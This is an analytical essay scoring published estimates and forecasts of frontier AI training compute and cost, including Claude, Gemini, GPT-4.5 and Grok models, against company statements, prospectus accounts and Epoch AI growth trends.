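Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that its training took 3.6e25 FLOP, which is 29 million H100-hours, or about $58 million at the standard conversion. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that the model had cost "a few $10M's" to train and declined to be more exact. He was responding to rumours that it had cost billions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*.

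"A few" could mean two, three or five. The table converts each reading into FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and the speed Meta achieved.

| Reading of the remark | H100-hours | Training compute | Imputed figure ÷ this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 million | 1.2e25 FLOP | 2.9 |
| $30 million | 15 million | 1.8e25 FLOP | 1.9 |
| $50 million | 25 million | 3.1e25 FLOP | 1.2 |

The imputed figure is too high on all three readings. On the middle one, its logarithmic error is +0.29, slightly smaller than the method's average miss of a factor of 2.2 and in the same direction as most of the misses in Epoch AI's own test. But the conversion from dollars to FLOP could easily be off by that much. If Anthropic paid $4 an hour for its chips, as is possible for early 2024, $30 million would have bought only 9e24 FLOP, and the imputed figure would be four times too high. If its chips ran at 50% of peak,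 the same money would have bought 2.7e25 FLOP. The right score is "consistent with the evidence, and probably somewhat high".

Epoch AI quotes Amodei's remark next to its imputed estimate but doesn't date the estimate, so it is unclear whether the estimate was published before he made the remark. The order matters less than it would for a judgement-based estimate, because imputation leaves the analyst little room to steer the result towards a known answer.

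Amodei knew the true cost, but he had a reason to make it sound modest. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn attention with a much cheaper model, and he was arguing that its savings were in line with the industry's normal fall in costs. He also didn't say what the cost covered. If it included derisking runs, the final run cost less than the table shows and the imputed figure is less accurate.

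He also wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", which contradicted a rumour that an unreleased model called Opus 3.5 had generated its training data. That removes one way his figure could understate the compute behind the model, because it does not leave out the training of a larger parent model.

The accounts make the rumoured billions implausible too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023 as $433 million. Amodei said the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay, so between about January and April 2024. With fourfold growth a year from the middle of 2023, Anthropic's bill would have been running at about $1.1 billion a year by then, or $270 million a quarter. A training run of $58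 million would have taken about a fifth of one quarter's bill, and one of $30 million about a ninth. (The same growth rate gives $2.4 billion for the first half of 2025, close to the $2.33 billion that Anthropic later reported, so the interpolation seems sound.)

The imputed compute is 95% of Llama 3.1 405B's, partly because of how the method works. The two models scored within half a point of each other on MMLU, and a curve that runs near Llama will assign similar compute to any model with similar scores. If Amodei meant about $30 million, Anthropic reached those scores with roughly half of Meta's compute in the same months of 2024, an advantage the imputation missed.

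Epoch AI's other entries also suggest that 3.6e25 is on the high side. When it estimated a later Claude model, it put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute at "around 1-4e25 FLOP", a range with a geometric midpoint of 2e25. It also imputed only 1.6e25 for Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of Anthropic's previous generation, so the 3.6e25 estimate implies that the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more than twice as much compute as Opus. This is possible if Anthropic trained the smaller model on many more tokens, but Epoch AI has no direct evidence that it did.

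### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It gave the figure to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on 24 February 2025, the day the model was released. Mollick had placed the model in a new generation trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, about ten times what the GPT-4 generation had used. Anthropic told him that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and that future models would be much bigger. He added a note to the article with this information, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted a few days later.

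Anthropic did not publish this figure. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* attributes the message to Anthropic's public relations staff, but TechCrunch had no confirmation from the company when it published the article. Mollick's note is therefore the only source for the figure, and later articles that repeat it add no evidence.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4e25 FLOP to train, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. Epoch derived the estimate and the range from Anthropic's comments on the cost, so the estimate is not scored here. The top of the range is the 1e26 that Anthropic ruled out, and the estimate is close to the geometric mean of the two ends.

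The remark can still narrow the range. At $2 per H100-hour, 1e26 FLOP costs $163 million, well above a few tens of millions. To do that much computation for $50 million, each H100 would have had to average 1.1e15 FLOP per second, more than its BF16 peak. Training in FP8 could reach that rate, but only by sustaining 56% of the FP8 peak, which would be unusually high. The table's range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.2e25 to 3.1e25 FLOP, fits the remark better.

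If Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet by doing more post-training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's base model, "a few tens of millions" could be the cost of the new work alone or the total. It is not publicly known whether the two models share a pre-training run.

The remark does test Mollick's first classification, which he made as an outsider who knew what the model could do. On the natural reading of the remark, his classification was too high by a factor of at least 3. He had compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with xAI's Grok 3, released a week earlier, and found their benchmark results similar. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6e26 FLOP to train, and rates the estimate high-precision because it is based on the training time, the hardware and statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. The two models' training compute therefore differed by a factor of at least 4.6, and by 15 to 38 if "a few tens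 of millions" means $20 million to $50 million.

Benchmark imputation would have assigned the two models about the same compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason at length before it answers, so part of the gap may come from compute used to answer. Even so, the comparison is a reason for caution when inferring one company's spending from another company's scores.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 without giving a cost or compute figure for either. Epoch AI lists 1.5e26 FLOP for Opus 4 and 5e25 for Sonnet 4 and labels both speculative. At the standard conversion, the Opus figure converts to 122 million H100-hours, or about $240 million.

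According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, and Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI describes Opus 4 as a larger model that almost certainly used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, and says it could be on the scale of "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

The only evidence about Opus 4 itself is the statement that it is larger. The rest is comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which Epoch AI lists at 6.4e25 and 4.6e26 FLOP, a factor of 7 apart. The geometric mean of those figures is 1.7e26, close to the 1.5e26 given for Opus 4, although Epoch AI doesn't say that it calculated the figure this way. If the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 (2.3e26) is more accurate, the mean rises to 3.3e26, well above the top of the range for Opus 4. An error in the GPT-4.5 figure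 may therefore have carried over to the estimate for another company's model.

Anthropic's message to Mollick slightly supports a high estimate of Opus 4's training compute. Three months before releasing the model, the company said its future models would be much bigger. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, Opus 4 would have used only 1.6 to 4 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would hardly make it much bigger. But Anthropic didn't say which future model it meant.

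### Testing Opus 4 against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, made it possible to set an upper limit on Anthropic's training costs. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, including $1.02 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $1.20 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

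These figures are useful because Anthropic rents its computing capacity and records the expense as the capacity becomes available. Its expense for a half-year is therefore roughly the price of the chips it could use in that period, which makes cloud prices the right comparison.

At $2 per H100-hour, $1.20 billion buys about 7.3e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 is a fifth of that ceiling. But the ceiling is too high to be much of a test, since Anthropic released Opus 4 in May and must have finished training it some weeks earlier.

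The accounts allow a tighter figure for the first quarter. Revenue for the half-year was $1.163 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in that quarter, so its compute bill was:

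$376 million ÷ 0.40 = $940 million

That leaves about $1.39 billion for the second quarter. Figures from a year later give a similar result. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. Its revenue was about $11.6 billion, so it spent about $5.6 billion on compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that this was 300% more than a year earlier, a fourfold rise, which implies about $1.4 billion for the second quarter of 2025. Both calculations use figures from the same prospectus, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but doesn't verify the accounts.

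| Estimate for Opus 4 | Cloud cost | Share of training, research and internal compute, first half of 2025 | Share of all compute, first quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e25 FLOP (low end) | $82 million | 7% | 9% |
| 1.5e26 FLOP (Epoch AI's figure) | $240 million | 20% | 26% |
| 2e26 FLOP (high end) | $327 million | 27% | 35% |
| 4.6e26 FLOP (the scale of Grok 3) | $750 million | 63% | 80% |

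The accounts give little evidence about the first three rows, but they make the last one unlikely. If training and research took the same share of compute in the first quarter as in the whole half-year, about 51%, they cost some $480 million, which buys 3e26 FLOP. A run on the scale of Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, would not have fitted into the quarter. Anthropic could have started the run in late 2024, when its quarterly compute bill was probably around $730 million on the same fourfold trend. Training and research would then have had about 5.3e26 FLOP available over the two quarters, and the run would have left only about 0.7e26 for experiments and other models.

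OpenAI's accounts suggest a lower figure for Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. At the same share, Anthropic would have spent only $120 million on all its final runs in the first half of 2025, enough for 7.3e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 add up to 2e26 FLOP, almost three times as much. But a smaller company that wants to match a larger one's flagship may well use a bigger share of its R&D compute for final runs, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. The comparison is therefore a reason to prefer the lower half of the 5e25 to 2e26 range, but not a strong one.

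The $1.20 billion is a reporter's estimate, because Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides costs between training, research and serving. Half-year figures in a prospectus are also usually unaudited. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still carries the standard warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

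### Project Rainier and the problem of other chips

Anthropic's largest known training site is Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for it, which runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips. The trade news site Forkast describes it as part of a multi-billion-dollar agreement with AWS and lists it alongside Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, a type of AI chip), AMD's chips, Microsoft's cloud and the SpaceX site in Memphis.

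Little of this capacity existed in time for Opus 4. Most of the contracts in the prospectus start in 2026, including a ten-year commitment to Amazon of at least $110 billion that begins in May. Forkast doesn't report how much of Rainier was running in early 2025. Outsiders expected the site to hold about 400,000 Trainium2 chips, which by a common conversion equal about 250,000 H100s. Running that many for 90 days would take 540 million H100-hours and cost $1.08 billion at $2 an hour, more than the entire compute bill in Anthropic's accounts for the first quarter of 2025. Unless Trainium was far cheaper than that, Anthropic can't have trained Opus 4 on a complete Rainier.

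Opus 4 didn't need a site of that size. A run of 1.5e26 FLOP over 90 days takes about 57,000 H100s, or about 90,000 Trainium2 chips by the same conversion. Anthropic's first-quarter bill would have covered about 220,000 H100s running continuously.

These conversions are weaker than the ones for OpenAI and Meta because Anthropic uses a mixture of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, its prospectus lists Trainium, TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and AMD GPUs but not the share of each. The prospectus also describes the company in 2026. The conversion from dollars to FLOP relies on the H100's rental price and on the speed Meta achieved with NVIDIA's software. Amazon and Google each sell their own chips, and as large investors in Anthropic they may offer it terms that ordinary customers would not get.

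If Trainium gave Anthropic the work of an H100 for $1 an hour, Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP would have cost about $120 million. The ceiling for the first half of 2025 would double to 1.5e27 FLOP, making a run as large as Grok 3's affordable again. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $30 million would have bought 3.7e25 FLOP, almost exactly the imputed figure. The imputation could therefore be accurate or twice too high depending on the chip, and Anthropic hasn't said which chips it used for either model.

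### Gemini 2

Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released as an experimental model in February 2025, because its algorithms were newer than those of the reference models and imputation would probably overstate its compute. Most of the reference models date from the middle of 2024, about seven months earlier. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 1.9 in seven months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of 2.8. So if imputation had given 5e25 FLOP, the true figure would have been about 1.8e25 to 2.6e25.

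Epoch AI could have divided by such a factor and published the result with a wide range, since the correction is about as large as the method's ordinary error. Leaving Gemini 2.0 Pro off the list is also somewhat inconsistent with including an imputed figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about three weeks later. The hardware evidence suggests that the GPT-4.5 figure is too low, so in the one comparable case something else apparently outweighed the bias that kept Gemini 2.0 Pro off the list.

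Epoch AI gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro but says it probably used more than 1e25 FLOP, because it performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google DeepMind had plenty of chips. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is weak evidence. Epoch AI imputed 1.6e25 FLOP for that model, which Google introduced a year earlier. After a year of threefold efficiency gains, a new model could match it with 5.3e24 FLOP, well under 1e25. The conclusion therefore depends on Google's resources and on the guess that Google used them. Epoch AI makes a similar argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it couldn't impute because it is a reasoning model.

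Google's disclosures about its chips set only a loose upper limit on Gemini 2.0's training compute. When Google launched the series in December 2024, it also opened clusters of up to 100,000 of its sixth-generation TPUs to customers. Each chip performs about as well as an H100 in BF16, so such a cluster would deliver about 2.6e26 FLOP in 90 days at the speed Meta achieved. Google could have used several clusters or a small part of one. Gemini 2.0 Pro therefore probably took between 1e25 and 2.6e26 FLOP, a range wide enough to include almost any serious forecast.

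Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 is slightly more specific. It describes training on multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips spread over several data centres, but doesn't give the number of pods or the duration. At 35% of peak, one pod would deliver about 1.1e25 FLOP in 90 days. Two pods would give 2.2e25 and twenty would give 2.2e26, so any compute estimate depends heavily on the undisclosed number of pods.

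Company-wide figures are no better. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing capacity equal to 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other AI products. Even the low end would deliver 2.6e27 FLOP in 90 days, ten times the limit from a single cluster, and the estimate is for a date ten months after Gemini 2.0 Pro came out. Google owns its chips, so there is no rental bill like Anthropic's to narrow the range.

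The best-known dated forecast about Google's training runs is for the generation before Gemini 2. In August 2023, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of the year, which is about 1e26 FLOP using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December. Epoch AI estimates that Ultra used 5e25 FLOP, so the forecast was about double that estimate, if Ultra is the right model to judge it by. Epoch AI's estimate combines benchmark imputation with hardware details, and a factor of 2 is within its likely error. SemiAnalysis based its forecast on Google's chip supply, not on open models.

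No dated forecast of Gemini 2's training compute based on open-model data seems to exist, and there is not enough public evidence to tell whether one was right.

### What the frontier formula would have given

The frontier formula grows Llama 3.1 405B's compute 4.5-fold a year, which gave 1.7e26 FLOP for a model released at the time of GPT-5. It can be applied to these models too.

| Model | Months after Llama 3.1 | Formula | What the evidence suggests | Formula ÷ evidence |
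|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 6.5 | 8.6e25 FLOP | 1e25 to 2.6e26 FLOP | 0.3 to 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 9.1e25 FLOP | 1.2e25 to 3.1e25 FLOP | 3 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 1.3e26 FLOP | 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP | 0.7 to 3 |

None of these estimates is a forecast, because the formula's rates date from December 2025, after the models were released. The estimate for Opus 4 appears to fit, but this is weak evidence because the range it is compared with is speculative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only one of these models with a company remark about its cost, and the formula's estimate for it is at least three times too high. Anthropic seems to have improved a mid-sized model largely through reasoning and post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 a few months later. A curve fitted to pre-training runs would not predict the cost of that approach.

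## Growth trends and model counts scored

Some of the best-known forecasts about training costs give a growth rate for the largest training runs, and others give the number of models that will pass a certain amount of compute. Because these forecasts don't name a model, any developer's run can count as the outcome. That makes them easier to score than a forecast about Gemini 2, but they are also easier to misuse.

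### The cost trend of 2.4 times a year

Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models in Epoch AI's database that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had a compute estimate. They kept the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute on release, and calculated the amortised cost of each model's final training run, including servers and networking. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against time, which gave growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. The first version of the paper, published in June 2024, gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The revised version gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

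For the forecast, they took GPT-4, the most expensive model they knew of, and let its cost grow at that rate until the start of 2027:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The ends of the first interval put the forecast between $560 million and $2.9 billion, a fivefold range, although most readers remember only the billion-dollar figure.

Open models contributed little to this trend. The method requires chip-hours, not test scores, and Cottier and colleagues took each model's hardware, training time and utilisation from its own publication where they could, including papers on closed models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. However, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to impute part of its compute figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the second most expensive model in the data.

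Open models mattered more as a check on cost estimates. For only two models, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, Cottier and colleagues knew both the resources used and, independently, the cost.

| Model | Reported cost of the final run | Cloud estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM-176B | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |

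The cloud estimate is closer for OPT and the amortised estimate is closer for BLOOM, and the worst of the four estimates is off by a factor of 2.8. BLOOM's reported cost was inferred, because its developers gave a total for the whole project and Cottier and colleagues assigned 37% of it to the final run, in line with its share of the energy. Both runs cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as GPT-4 by the amortised method.

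The weakest input is the price of Google's TPUs. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues estimated about $5,000 a chip, midway on a logarithmic scale between a guess at the manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. Excluding the models trained on TPUs leaves only 22 and raises the growth rate of cost to 3.0 times a year, which is closer to what the growth of compute would suggest. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, put the growth in cost at about threefold a year, because compute grew fourfold while hardware became 1.3 times more efficient.

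### The cost trend against GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

The hardware-based estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5 is a cloud cost. The other useful test is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. xAI trained it at Colossus, its Memphis data centre, which ran mainly on mobile gas turbines. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, or roughly 100,000 chips running for 100 days. Epoch AI based this on what it knew about Grok 3, the previous model, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

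Epoch AI estimated that the Grok 4 run cost $490 million, both by pricing the chips at a rental rate of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and by adding electricity to the depreciation of purchased chips. Cottier and colleagues had found cloud costs about twice as high as amortised ones, so the newer calculation evidently includes more depreciation than their 2024 formula did. Under that formula, chips lose 32% of their value a year, so the run's 246 million chip-hours would cause depreciation equal to the full value of about 9,000 chips. An H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 with its share of servers and networking. Adding $25 million to $62 million for electricity brings the cost of the run to between $240 million and $500 million.

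The table extends the trend from GPT-4 to each release date. The cloud column doubles the amortised one.

| Model | Trend, amortised | Trend, cloud | Estimated cost | Trend ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $220 million | $445 million | $390 million, cloud | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | $305 million | $610 million | $490 million, cloud | 1.2 |
| Grok 4, 2024 formula | $305 million | | $240 million to $500 million, amortised | 0.6 to 1.3 |

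This is a good result for a trend that used no data from after 2023. A scorer who compared the amortised $220 million with GPT-4.5's cloud cost would wrongly conclude that the trend was too low by a factor of nearly two.

The billion-dollar forecast resolves at the start of 2027 and may prove too high. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $540 million to $1 billion at cloud prices, if the duration that Infobae gives without a source is right. By September 2026, the trend had reached about $1.7 billion in cloud terms, or 1.7 to 3.1 times as much. Poleg's chart of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database is also below the trend. As of July 2026, it shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to about $400 million amortised, compared with about $740 million on the trend. But the chart can include only runs for which Epoch AI has a cost, and developers have disclosed very little about the runs of 2026,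 so a larger run may already exist.

Epoch AI has raised its estimate of the growth in training costs to a factor of 3.5 a year, according to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, that rate gives about $730 million for Grok 4, 1.5 times Epoch AI's own estimate, and $4.7 billion at the start of 2027. The older, slower rate has fitted the known runs better.

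### The compute trend of 4 to 5 times a year

In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year for the training compute of notable and frontier models. It estimated that compute grew 4.1 times a year across all notable models since 2010. Among models in the ten largest at release, the rate was 5.3, but only 4.2 after a slowdown around 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used enormous amounts of compute for their time. For the ten largest language models, the rate was 5.0 from mid-2020, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI attributed most of the longer-run growth to higher spending and the rest to better hardware.

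Epoch AI tested the growth rate by projecting from GPT-3, which used about 3e23 FLOP in 2020, to Gemini Ultra's release in December 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 4e25 FLOP and growth of 5 times gives 8e25, compared with an estimated 5e25 for Ultra. The test is weakened by Ultra being among the models used to calculate the rate. Epoch AI also ran a fairer test using only models released before GPT-3. Depending on the models chosen, the growth rate was 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, which gives 8e24 or 7e25 FLOP after the 2.8 years to GPT-4. GPT-4's 2.1e25 falls within that range, but the high projection is almost nine times the low one.

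A projection made in May 2024 for the end of February 2025 is a real forecast. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 5 times a year gives about 4.9e26 FLOP by then, and growth of 4 times a year gives 3.2e26. Three of the models already discussed came out in that month.

| Model | Estimated training compute | 5-times trend ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 FLOP | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.5, from hardware | 2.3e26 FLOP | 2.1 |
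| GPT-4.5, from test scores | 6.4e25 FLOP | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 FLOP | 14 |

Grok 3 falls on the 5-times trend line, and it is the relevant model because the forecast concerns the largest run. However, its compute estimate is somewhat doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP. Reaching that total in 246 million H100-hours would require 57% of the chip's peak BF16 speed, which is above the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. Training in FP8 would explain the high figure. At the speed Meta achieved, the same hours would deliver only 3.0e26 FLOP, and Grok 3, which took fewer hours, would have used even less compute. In that case, the 5-times trend was at least 1.6 times too high, and the 4-times trend was about right.

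After Grok 3, the known training runs fall below the trend line. Growth of 5 times a year from GPT-4 gives 8.8e26 FLOP for July 2025, which is 1.8 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. For September 2026 it gives 5.6e27 FLOP, which is 6 to 8 times the compute implied by Astra's reported duration. Growth of 4 times a year also gives too high a figure for that date, by a factor of 3 to 4.

Hardware capacity gives a rough check on whether a secret run could have closed the gap. Lee's calculation implies that the largest data centre could supply about 4.8e26 FLOP a month in December 2025, when the 5-times trend had reached 1.7e27 FLOP. A run that matched the trend would have needed the whole site for three and a half months. For a December release, that training would have happened earlier, when the site was presumably smaller. A developer could still have combined several sites, as OpenAI did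 for GPT-4.5, or trained in FP8, but the largest run of late 2025 was probably below the trend.

Yet the November 2026 dashboard still shows growth of 5 times a year since 2020. Both findings can be true because the dashboard's rate covers the five largest models over more than six years, so one slow year barely changes it. Missing data may also hide a slowdown, since a leading model with no compute estimate cannot lower the fitted line. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI's overview of its research still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

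Some slowing was foreseeable. According to Epoch AI, training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, since a developer that waits can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run lengths stop growing and nothing replaces that growth, compute growth will fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

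### The largest run and everyone's next model

The factor of 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reflects a misuse of the trend rather than a failure of it. The fitted line gives the growth rate of the ten largest models, so extending it from GPT-4, the largest model of its day, forecasts the next record. It does not predict what a company without the record will release in a given month. Readers commonly used it to predict such releases, and Mollick did something similar when he first classified Claude 3.7 Sonnet by its generation.

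Epoch AI fitted separate trends for three companies and found growth of about 5 times a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 times for Meta. It suggested that the 5-times figure "might also apply to individual companies". The intervals were wide, at 3 to 10 times for OpenAI, and Anthropic wasn't among the three.

The company trends hold up moderately well as descriptions of each company's largest models. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.4 times a year on the hardware-based estimate, near the bottom of the interval for its trend. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's compute grew between 2.5 and 8 times a year, though the compute range for Opus 4 is speculative.

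Meta's models provide better data for checking the growth trend. Epoch AI used parameter and token counts to calculate a training compute of 5.2e25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025 while it was still in training. Growth of 7 times a year from Llama 3.1 405B gives about 1.5e26 FLOP for April 2025, almost three times as much.

Companies often follow their largest model with a smaller one. GPT-5 followed GPT-4.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out almost a year after Claude 3 Opus, which appears to be much larger but probably didn't take more compute to train. Developers had found cheaper gains in post-training, and Transformer reports that Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, attributed the pause in scaling pre-training to them. He expected the pause to end once reasoning gave only ordinary returns. If he is right, companies' next models will move back towards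 the trend line, but from a much lower starting point.

### Forecasts that did not use open models

Executives have information about future training runs that trend lines don't include. In August 2023, according to Meyer, Amodei suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. In a conversation published by the investment firm a16z, he expected several companies, not just one, to reach costs on the order of $1 billion.

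He repeated the forecast in April 2024 on Ezra Klein's podcast, in a passage that the blog New Savanna (2024) reproduces. He calculated cloud cost by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run and by the hourly rent. He said models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three, and those in training, due later in 2024 or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion". He expected $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026.

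GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are the obvious models to score the first step against. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, so the $1 billion forecast was 2.6 times too high. Grok 3 must have cost less than Grok 4's $490 million, which makes the forecast at least twice too high. Amodei's forecast does better if "closer" is read literally, since $390 million is nearer to $1 billion than to $100 million as a ratio. Even so, the trend line of Cottier and colleagues came within 10 to 20%, and they noted at the time that his forecast ran ahead of it.

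The deadline for the forecast's second step is the end of 2026. If Astra cost at most about $1 billion, the $5 billion figure is at least five times too high. A $5 billion run would also have used most of Anthropic's compute spending for the second quarter of 2026. Speaking later at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said models were now approaching a cost of $10 billion. That figure is closer to the price of the hardware than to the cost of a training run, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that clusters already under construction cost on the order of $10 billion to buy. But Amodei had defined his figure as the cost of renting the compute, so the hardware price does not count in favor of his forecast.

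Sevilla called his 2030 projection of $140 billion for the hardware behind the most expensive model "a naive extrapolation". Epoch AI projected in 2024 that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, which is an estimate of what the industry could supply, not of what open models show a developer to need. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by the start of 2030 takes growth of 3.8 times a year from Grok 4's 5e26 in July 2025, or 5 to 5.5 times a year from the 6.8e26 to 9.1e26 that the reported duration implies for Astra. Any further delay raises the required rate again.

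### How many models pass a threshold

Forecasts of how many models will exceed 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP are useful because some laws impose duties for models trained with more compute than that. Two groups published such forecasts in spring 2025, shortly after Grok 3's release.

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* started from the total supply of compute and divided it among models. They assumed that compute for all AI work grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of one published forecast (3.4) and the historical rate for training (6.3). They allocated 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 to training released models. The largest model of the year gets between 5% and 50% of that share, and the rest goes to smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in size received roughly ten times as much compute. They produced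 the intervals from a thousand random draws of these inputs.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published at the end of May 2025, starts with the largest training run, which it projects from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then extrapolates the number of notable models per year and distributes them below the largest run according to the historical pattern. Its ranges come from scenarios, including a conservative one in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030 and an aggressive one in which it reaches about $1 trillion.

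| Threshold and date | April 2025 forecast (90% interval) | May 2025 forecast (range of scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1e25 FLOP, end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | |
| Over 1e25 FLOP, end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | |
| Over 1e26 FLOP, end of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| Over 1e26 FLOP, end of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Over 1e27 FLOP, end of 2026 | 2 (0 to 5) | |

The close agreement at 1e26 is weak confirmation because both groups used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes estimates based on open-model data. For 2024, Kumar and Manning fixed the largest model at GPT-4o's 3.8e25 FLOP, which Epoch AI had imputed from open models. They report 23 models over 1e25 at the end of 2024, against 24 in Epoch AI's count. Their backtest for 2020 to 2023 is also weak confirmation because those years supplied the model's parameters, though all twelve historical counts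 fell inside the 90% intervals.

Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, at 33. Kumar and Manning's figures rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. At a constant growth rate, that implies about 32 models in mid-2025, so their forecast was on course. The count had already passed the lower end of their interval for December 2025.

There is too little evidence to score the forecasts at 1e26. On the same list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 1e26, and the one for Opus 4 is speculative. GPT-4.5 would be a third on the hardware-based estimate. Grok 4 may be a fourth, but it may not count separately, because Epoch AI's forecast treats models built on the same pre-training run as one. A count of two to four by July is compatible with a forecast of 7 for the end of the year and makes 10 look somewhat high. Astra has almost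 certainly passed 1e26 since then.

### Why the counts move

A model count is no firmer than the compute estimates behind it. Epoch AI included the eight models without a figure because of their performance and their developers' resources. It left out another 22 that it thinks fall short of 1e25, though it cannot be sure. Even if every listed model belonged there, the true number in mid-2025 could have been as high as 55.

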